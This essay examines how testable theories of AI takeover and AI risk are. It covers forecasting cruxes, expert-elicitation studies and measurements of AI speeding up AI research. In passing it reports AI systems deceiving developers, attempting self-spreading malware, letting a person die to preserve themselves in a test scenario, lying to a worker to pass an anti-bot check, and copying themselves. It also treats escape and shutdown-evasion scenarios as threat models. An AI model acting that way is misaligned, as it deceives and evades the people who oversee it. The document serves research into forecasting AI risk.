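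Another reply, which is correct, is that a claim can be hard to check and still be true. The final outcome of a process is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can predict the minute in which a radioactive atom with a one-minute half-life will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. Physicists can be this confident because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms, and there is no such record for superintelligence. The reply is therefore a good reason not to dismiss the theory, but it can't justify near-certainty. Lawfare's review of the book similarly finds the thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last of these is the easiest to observe.

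If the takeover theory and a more hopeful one predict the same events until the decisive moment, the hopeful theory is just as untestable until then. Showing that a theory makes no distinctive predictions does not make it more or less likely to be true.

Some readers objected that Barnett and colleagues accept only one kind of evidence. One commenter on their Effective Altruism Forum essay argued that if a person can devise a strategy for deceiving an AI's trainers, we should worry that a future model could too, even if current models can't. That seems right, since a good argument can change what we ought to believe without any new experiment. But Barnett and colleagues also argue against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced a species that invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can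 act only on the genome, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think gradient descent is closer to the way a child's brain learns from its culture. The same commenter answered that trainers can influence those parameters only through a simple scoring function and update rule, which gives them little fine control.

This exchange is more useful than the argument over the word "unfalsifiable" because it leads to an experiment. Researchers could train many models towards stated goals, ask people to predict how each will behave in unfamiliar situations, and compare the predictions with the models' behavior. Accurate predictions, even in situations far from the training data, would weaken the analogy with evolution, while poor predictions would weaken the analogy with upbringing.

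The complaint about Yudkowsky's record is only partly fair. In a published conversation, he and Ngo discussed whether GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was evidence for rival views. Yudkowsky conceded that it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. He also said he still didn't believe that developers could reach human-equivalent performance by simply extending the GPT design to 300 trillion parameters and 10 trillion training samples.

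### Counting good and bad behaviour as support

Yudkowsky and Soares list their evidence about current systems in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to let a person die to protect themselves. xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They write that this list looks just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts. They also say that AI models' ordinary helpfulness is "not in tension" with the theory, because developers train models to seem helpful.

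If failures in extreme tests support Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that AIs have alien drives, clean results must count against it, even if it sounds as though nothing could. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of failing badly in some extreme test if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 60% chance if AIs are easy to make nice. A failure then favours the alien-drives theory by 1.5 to 1, while a clean result favours the other theory by 40% to 10%, or 4 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that everyday helpfulness is weak evidence, but because they cite failures in extreme cases, they would have to count it against their theory if models began to pass those tests.

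Barnett and colleagues compare the argument about surface friendliness to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work. The cookies could be poisoned, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a generous colleague and a poisoner would both bring cookies, so the cookies are little evidence of motive. We eat them because long experience has taught us that poisoners are rare, and we have no comparable experience of superhuman AIs. The disagreement is therefore about how probable dangerous motives were before anyone observed friendly behavior.

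The essay's alternative theory has a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues say that the bad behaviour on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler, for example, was a real person. But models learn from human writing, and humans have done almost everything, so a "human drives" theory could explain nearly any misconduct. S.K. offers a better kind of counterexample in GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which few humans share. S.K. also notes that human drives would be little comfort, since some humans have done terrible things with them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith raises the possibility that a tangle of strange drives produces today's mostly safe behaviour. If so, a model's strangeness would not show that it is dangerous.

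Optimists can protect their theory in the same way. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues from the niceness of current models that developers are basically succeeding at getting AIs to do what people intend. Its author, to their credit, invites counter-evidence. But if an optimist counts every nice model as a success and every nasty one as a bug that developers will learn from, no model's behavior can count against the theory.

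Both sides could agree on a set of extreme tests before the next models come out and state how many they expect the models to fail. They should then publish every result, including the passes. A list of incidents can't show how common failures are, and it depends on who looks for them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says Claude appears so often because Anthropic is the only company setting up the relevant experiments. An optimist should also say in advance what would count as a failed repair, such as the same kind of deception returning in two successive models after developers had claimed to fix it.

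### Words that shift and dates that slide

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people concluded, probably correctly, that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. But someone who draws the same conclusion about every task a machine masters will never have to admit that a machine is intelligent. The term "AGI" is vague enough to allow this, and vague enough for a company to announce AGI when its product meets some weaker definition.

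"Control" is just as ambiguous. Barnett and colleagues expect future AIs to resist control in some circumstances but not others. At that stage, an optimist could say humans are in control because the AIs can't take over, while a pessimist could say they aren't because nobody can reliably shut the AIs down.

A definition helps, but people can argue about definitions too, so it is safer for the two camps to classify some borderline cases in advance. For example, they could decide whether people control an AI system that its owner can stop within an hour, but only by shutting down a hospital network. If they disagree about this case today, they know that a later argument about it will be about the meaning of "control". They can instead avoid the word and forecast how many such systems there will be.

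Dates cause a different problem. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Others have since made similar forecasts from later starting dates. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that predictions of technological doom rarely end in an admission of error. Instead, he says, the public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse and then loses interest. He also notes that careful intellectuals speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong, and that Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates.

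A forecaster can push back her predicted date in good faith. Suppose that in 2026 she gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 20% in 2031–35, 20% in 2036–50, and 20% later or never. If she spreads each chance evenly over its period, her median date is 2033. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, each of the other three possibilities now has a one-third chance, and her median moves to 2043. The median has moved ten years in under five because she ruled out the years that passed, not because she changed her mind.

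A theorist can repair this by publishing her whole probability distribution over dates. Readers can then calculate where her median should move if the predicted event has not yet happened. If they calculate 2043 and she announces 2043, she is following her own forecast. If she instead announces 2036 or 2055, she should explain why, and by Lakatos's standard the explanation should imply something new that readers can check. *AI 2027* published medians from the start, though its dates have since changed. A theorist who refuses to give any date avoids being wrong about timing, but can never gain support from being right about it.

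### "Unless we act"

People usually issue warnings to prevent something, so a condition such as "unless we act" makes sense. But it can also excuse every failed prediction, because forecasters can claim that the warning worked whenever the disaster doesn't happen. Landau-Taylor finds this kind of condition in predictions made between the world wars, when writers and statesmen asked whether civilisation could pull back before new weapons destroyed it.

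A warning can deserve credit even if the disaster it predicted didn't happen, as the case of the ozone layer shows. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to restrict the gases. The damage had begun to appear before anyone took decisive action. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is harder to defend. Landau-Taylor cites its prediction of mass starvation and collapse within the 1970s. Its defenders can say that better crops prevented this, but that is an excuse unless Ehrlich had said beforehand that better crops would be enough.

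Someone who warns that AI will cause a catastrophe unless people act should define what counts as acting and give two forecasts, one if people act and one if they don't. Suppose a pessimist gives a 60% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 without a treaty that halts development, and 5% with one. A sceptic says 5% in both cases. If there is no treaty and no catastrophe by 2040, the evidence favours the sceptic by about 2.4 to 1, because the sceptic gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe without a treaty and the pessimist gave 40%. If there is a treaty and no catastrophe, the evidence favours neither, because both gave that a 95% chance under a treaty.

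Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is fairly testable. According to S.K., they want to ban superintelligence research until someone fully solves alignment. Ordinary safety testing falls far short of that, so if companies built a superintelligence and humanity survived, Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't attribute the survival to safety testing.

### Can slow diffusion explain everything?

The view of AI as normal technology can also become hard to test. Kapoor and Narayanan base it on slow adoption, so it is compatible with almost any laboratory achievement. They can also discount fast adoption if people use the technology lightly. In their 2025 essay, they respond to a finding that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024 by saying that this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

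The reply was reasonable, since hours of use are a better guide to economic change than the number of people who have tried a chatbot. But if hours rise, a defender could shift the test to productivity, then to GDP, and then say that organisations haven't yet reorganised. Each measure does respond later than the one before, so it would be hard to tell whether the defender was being patient or evasive.

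Kapoor and Narayanan's theory is easier to refute than this suggests, since they say strong AGI within a decade would refute it. But that test could take most of the decade to resolve. They could add an earlier one by choosing one measure of adoption now and stating how fast adoption would have to be to contradict their theory. For instance, they might say that if AI does work equivalent to 20% of US paid hours by 2031, diffusion wasn't slow, whatever productivity figures show. Their opponents would have to say what level by the same date would count against rapid transformation.

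### What would refute "if we slow down, a rival wins"?

People who oppose a pause in AI development often say that a rival company or country would take the lead. As usually stated, this claim is very hard to refute, because it goes untested if nobody slows down. If the rival stays behind, supporters of the claim can say it is because the leader kept racing, and if the rival catches up, they can say the leader should have raced harder.

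Evidence about a rival can also fail to change plans. The United States started its atomic bomb project mainly because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of very few scientists who left. There were other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan, but hardly anyone had decided in advance what they would do if there turned out to be no race.

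The claim becomes testable if we break it into parts. Say the leader is L months ahead and pauses for P months, while the rival continues at a fraction r of its normal speed. The rival takes the lead if r × P is greater than L. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month pause, the rival would have to keep up more than half its normal speed. That might be difficult if it depends on copying the leader's published methods or training on the output of its models. At 40% of normal speed, the rival would gain 4.8 months and still be behind.

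Analysts can estimate L from test results, and they can learn something about r from how much rivals slow down when a leading company stops publishing a line of research. Someone who makes the race argument should say which values of L and r would change their mind. They should also define "wins", because leading on benchmarks for a few months is very different from gaining lasting military dominance. Advocates of a pause should make a similar forecast. If they expect rivals to slow down too, they could name the size of training run in a rival country that would show they were wrong.

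### Saying how much an observation would matter

All this can be done for a real event. In early 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded the forecasts and explained how he would respond if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit for having given that outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did. Christiano would also raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

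These numbers also imply that he should have lowered his forecast to just under 24% if no AI had won, since 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%.

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* describes the gold-medal scores that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported in July 2025. Yudkowsky had made a clear prediction in advance and did better than a well-informed opponent. This is the kind of success that Barnett and colleagues, in an essay published four months later, say his theory never produces. But the prediction was about the speed of progress, so it didn't test the part of the theory they mainly criticise, that AIs have alien motives.

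Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, also set out before the contest what different results would mean. Its *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that a gold medal for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialised mathematics system, might mean nothing if the problems happened to need little creativity. Afterwards, its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* pointed out that AI systems had already been performing at about this level. In May, for example, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a fairly hard problem from the US olympiad.

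Christiano's one-bit update and Epoch AI's disappointment are compatible. Evidence had accumulated since 2022, and by July 2025 anyone who had followed it would have given a gold medal a much higher chance than 8%. A forecaster who had already updated on each earlier result should not have added the full bit when the medal was announced, because that would count the same progress twice.

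## Getting indicators out of experts who disagree

Christiano wrote down in advance how much an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal would change his view, but few experts do this unprompted. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have tried to get such statements from experts through private interviews and two months of argument between opposing camps. An older method, the question cluster, starts from scenarios instead.

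### From an interview to a question

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions). The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as world population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The expert then spent five or ten minutes thinking of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise this probability a lot. The expert chose the best one, or combined several, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened.

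They then did the same for 2050 and 2070, all within about an hour. The result is a conditional tree, a series of events with an updated forecast of extinction for each. Experts who expected fast progress found these dates too late, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own. The interviewers also wished they had asked how likely each event was, because the value of a crux depends on that too.

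A separate team drafted the forecasting questions so that the experts didn't have to. For each idea, the team wrote several versions and compared how much of the expert's meaning each one kept, when it might give a misleading yes or no, and how hard it would be to settle. It also adjusted thresholds that made an event almost certain or almost impossible. This produced 75 questions, although the team never finished the wording of some.

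One expert had imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, as if they were on a blacklist, with serious harm and a feeble response. The team's version, the "administrative disempowerment" question, resolves to yes if any of these things happens in a single country by 2030:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their money for a year, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
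- In a liberal democracy, AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months, for example through flight bans or revoked passports.
- AI systems restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for at least three months.
- AI systems legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

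The writers put real figures beside several of these thresholds. They noted, for instance, that about 2.5% of voting-age Americans had lost the vote because of felony convictions, and that about 0.2% of the US population was on a sex offender registry, which can limit where people live. Other question-writers should do the same, so that forecasters can see that a yes would mean something well beyond what bureaucracies already do.

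The translated question still omits two conditions the expert wanted, serious harm and an inadequate response. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms, and some platforms use AI to estimate users' ages. If this counts as AI restricting access to part of the internet, a child-protection law could cause a question about disempowerment to resolve positively. Excluding restrictions that an elected legislature has ordered would fix the problem.

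### Were the questions more informative?

Eight superforecasters, whose average forecast of extinction was 0.25%, first judged each question in about a minute. The team picked a shortlist from these judgements and from rankings by five colleagues standing in for worried experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts, whose average forecast was 16.8%, each rated a random few of those questions. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

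The scores below are percentages of the maximum value of information, where 100% would mean learning whether AI causes extinction.

| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally, and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
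| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI deceives its developers | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| High AI spending, hard alignment, little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved superintelligence alignment (platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
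| AI matches graduate students in an expert-run exam (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters rated 13 interview questions, and nine of those scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

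The topics differed too. About 20% of the interview set concerned harms from AI and another 20% concerned alignment, compared with 7% and 12% of the platform questions. A larger share of the platform questions concerned AI progress (48% against 36%) and society, politics and the economy (33% against 24%). One member of the team checked 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment and found that existing platform questions fully or mostly captured only two.

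The advantage over the platforms is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Most of the disempowerment question's score comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised a forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's forecast extinction risk therefore came from cases where the event happened, and the question scored 25%. Without this answer, the question's average would have been about 0.5%, and the advantage would have been about sixfold instead of ninefold.

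The same person had scored the question at only 1.8% two months earlier, in the one-minute round. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between superforecasters' quick scores and their considered ones was only 0.03. Either a minute is too short to judge a crux, or people don't have stable opinions about these cruxes. The second possibility would be worse for the method, since 20 minutes might not be enough either.

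The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the platforms. McCaslin and colleagues chose most of their 13 questions because someone had rated them as informative, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. Filtering by these ratings can't have helped much with the 2030 questions, given how poorly the ratings predicted the later scores. Still, a better test would have filtered both sets the same way.

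The experts rated only two platform questions, and one of them came third in their ranking of the later questions. We therefore have little evidence that the interviews produced better questions than the platforms for people who are already worried. The interviewees also weren't typical experts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, whereas the median expert in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament put it at 3%.

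The worried experts expected to learn much less from the 2030 questions (0.63% on average) than from those resolving in 2050 to 2070 (5.9%). The sample was small, but this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .043). If the difference is real, the people most concerned about AI expect to get most of their evidence when, by their own account, it may be too late to act on it.

Even the direction of an update can be unclear. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after an administrative warning shot as without one, when a scare might also push governments to act. The researchers replied that very few experts had answered, and that this kind of harm might not prompt a useful response. They added that worried participants in their other study would become less worried after a series of deadly AI disasters,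 mostly because they expected people to react. A question about warning shots should therefore specify the type of harm, and may need a second question about how people would respond.

### Two camps look for a common crux

Interviews uncover one person's cruxes at a time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

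The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts cited a reason from outside the debate, which was that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

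Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement, because each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. Such stubbornness isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% of responses reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% called the matter complicated.

The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that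 the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

This is partly a matter of arithmetic. The invented forecaster and sceptic discussed earlier both gave an AI disaster by 2035 a 20% chance. Their forecasts of catastrophe began at 10% and 1%, a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap would be 27 points after a disaster and 4.5 without one. Weighted by the 20% and 80% chances of those outcomes, the average gap is still 9 points.

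The same happens with any consistent numbers, provided that the two agree on how likely the event is and the same person remains the more worried. They can expect their forecasts to converge only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose the sceptic gives the disaster only a 5% chance but would raise their forecast to 10.5% on seeing it. If we use a compromise probability of 10% for the disaster, the expected gap falls to 6 points. Camps that predict the same near future will therefore find no crux that they expect to bring them together. Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team had this problem at their workshop. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar point in its summary, that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

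A crux can still be informative to each camp separately. At least half of the participants in each camp had a question whose answer would be at least 5–10% as informative as learning the outcome. The researchers compare this to an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, a concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6.2%, and if it didn't, the forecast would rise to 29.7%.

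The camps mostly cared about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of capability progress mattered little to either camp. Some alarming events might not change a forecast at all. In an example published with the study's data by the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people by 2030, but would keep a 3% forecast of catastrophe whether or not the attack happened.

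Both camps said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This is reasonable if the peers are responding to evidence, but it makes a poor public indicator. If everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, a whole camp can keep its view after the evidence has changed.

The camps were closer over longer periods. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned participants a 40% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned participants' was 2045.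 The camps therefore disagree most about how long very capable AI would take to become that main force, and few of the 2030 cruxes bear directly on this.

### Clusters of short-range questions

Both studies required people to forecast extinction or something close to it, which many of them found hard. Question clusters avoid this problem. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who later worked on both studies, proposed the clusters in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *A Better Crystal Ball*. Scenario planners imagine several very different futures but usually can't tell which is coming, while forecasters give accurate probabilities but only for narrow questions about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested writing a set of short-range questions for each scenario and using the answers as early signs of which future was emerging.

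Michael Page, Catherine Aiken and Dewey Murdick set out a similar procedure in *Future Indices* (2020), for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. An analyst starts with a scenario, lists what would drive it, and finds a measurable quantity for each driver. A crowd of forecasters then predicts those quantities, and the analyst combines the forecasts into an index.

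Suppose the scenario is that governments take control of the leading AI companies. Military demand might be one driver, so forecasters could predict the share of these companies' revenue that will come from defence contracts in 2028. Other questions could cover government shareholdings, security clearances for staff and limits on publishing research. If each of five questions has a 60% chance of a yes when the scenario is on its way and 40% when it isn't, a single yes favours the scenario by only 1.5 to 1. Four yeses and a no favour it by about 3.4 to 1, if nothing but the scenario links the answers.

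A cluster of questions can also give a signal before any of them resolve. If forecasters raise their probabilities on most of the questions in the same month, a government can immediately ask why. But the forecasters may only be reacting to the same news story. Believers and sceptics may also disagree about which answers favour which scenario, though they can settle this beforehand with a table of probabilities like the one adapted from Heuer's method.

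McCaslin and colleagues' survey covered sixteen combinations of four events that were in effect a small cluster tied to extinction: administrative disempowerment, cheap pathogens, mass deaths and power-seeking. On average, the seven superforecasters who completed it would become 10.7 times as worried about extinction if all four happened, and about 0.3 times as worried if none did.

### Which of the events have happened?

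The participants made these forecasts before 2025, and some of the events have since happened or come close. The superforecasters gave the deception question a 32% chance of resolving yes by 2030, and the experts gave it 66%. One of the three ways it can resolve yes is for a top AI company to report publicly that one of its own state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively. Taken literally, this has happened, for example when Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied.

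The event the question asked about had arguably happened before the forecasters rated the question in July 2023. That March, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4, during a safety test, told a hired worker it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve an anti-bot puzzle for it. The expert behind the question had imagined something worse, in which a deployed system did something bad and an investigation found that it wasn't a mistake. The forecasters presumably also had something worse in mind. On average, the superforecasters said that a yes would make extinction 3.2 times as likely, but it would be silly to triple a forecast because of an event they already knew about. When any one of several conditions is enough for a yes, the easiest one to meet largely determines what a yes means.

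The power-seeking question has a similar weakness. It resolves yes only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million, after it has done something like hacking, spreading itself or evading their control on its own initiative. An early version of Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-spreading malware in tests, and leading models easily meet the $5 million threshold. Whether the question has resolved may therefore depend on what counts as disabling a system. The wording doesn't settle whether stopping one running copy is enough or whether a company has to retire the whole model.

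Part of the METR crux has come true as well. In 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two freely downloadable models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the crux also involves acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, and a small downloadable model is much easier to copy than a leading one. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's study complained that one of its criteria was far harder than the rest for models built to run on specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers. A single yes-or-no answer doesn't show this kind of partial progress, so forecasting each ability separately would be better.

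The experts' top question, on whether aligned AGI will be missing in 2070, has a flaw that may have gone unnoticed at the time. To count as AGI, a system must score at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects of a well-known multiple-choice test. In 2024, Gema and colleagues reported errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A system that answered every virology question correctly could therefore be marked below 75% and not count as AGI, and the question could resolve to yes because of a bad answer key.

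Events have also moved quickly on lethal technologies, one of the sceptics' main concerns. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. AI had already crossed one important threshold that most of the experts hadn't expected it to reach until 2030.

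### Did anyone change their mind?

Two of the seven superforecasters, both sceptics, raised their forecasts of extinction between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether recent events or working through sixteen scenarios had persuaded the two. Both changes came before most of the events described above, so they don't show whether people update on their cruxes as promised. The researchers suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. It would be better to ask sooner about any crux that has been met early, before people forget what they meant by it.

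Other panels give indirect evidence. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, about a survey in April and May 2026, reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. However, these were different people, and a larger impact isn't necessarily more dangerous.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI progress surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts had given 24.6%.

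The sceptics can consistently admit that AI improved faster than they expected and still think that it won't kill everyone, because capability progress was never one of their main cruxes. But they should revise their other forecasts. If AI is ahead of their schedule, the demonstrations of dangerous behaviour that they said would persuade them should also arrive sooner, if they are possible at all.

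## Indicators for rapid AI progress and AI takeover

The takeover theory combines three claims that people can examine separately: AI speeds up its own development, some AI systems come to pursue goals their makers did not intend, and those systems gain the means to act on their goals. A takeover doesn't require self-acceleration, because such systems could also seize power slowly, but self-acceleration would leave people less time to notice and fix a problem.

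As of December 2026, there is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, although most of it is secret. Many incidents might show unintended goals, but they are ambiguous. Public evidence about AI's means of taking over comes mostly from security failures.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities may advance fast, but their view is harder to reconcile with a feedback loop in which better AI does better research and so quickly produces still better AI. If AI is a normal technology, the need for experiments, computing power and feedback from real users should hold the loop back, much as slow institutions hold back other uses of AI. A defender of the view could accept a one-time gain in research speed but should expect it to level off, whereas most people who expect a takeover think the gain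 will keep growing.

The easiest way to measure AI R&D acceleration (how much faster AI progresses because AI does part of the research) is to ask people who use AI at work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. But people are poor judges of their own speedup. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, and still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

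METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had before, but its follow-up trial couldn't show how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

The amount of code an AI company produces is easy to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This certainly does not mean that they did eight times as much research, because writing code is only part of the job. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

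Neither method shows how fast the models themselves are improving. For that, researchers can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks much as an exam board combines papers of different difficulty. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, even models with no benchmarks in common. But as with IQ, the units depend on the modelling assumptions. Ten points at the top of the scale need not represent as much progress as ten points at the bottom, so a claim that progress has doubled is hard to support.

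### What METR found at Anthropic

The public part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's own version of this index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

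The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models out. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic also told them when each model had become available to most employees. This let them place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. In their main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

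That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as about how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

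The shape of the trend also matters, because one good idea could produce a single jump in scores, while a steeper slope needs a cause that keeps operating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change in slope. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. So the lasting part of the acceleration may be smaller than the headline figure.

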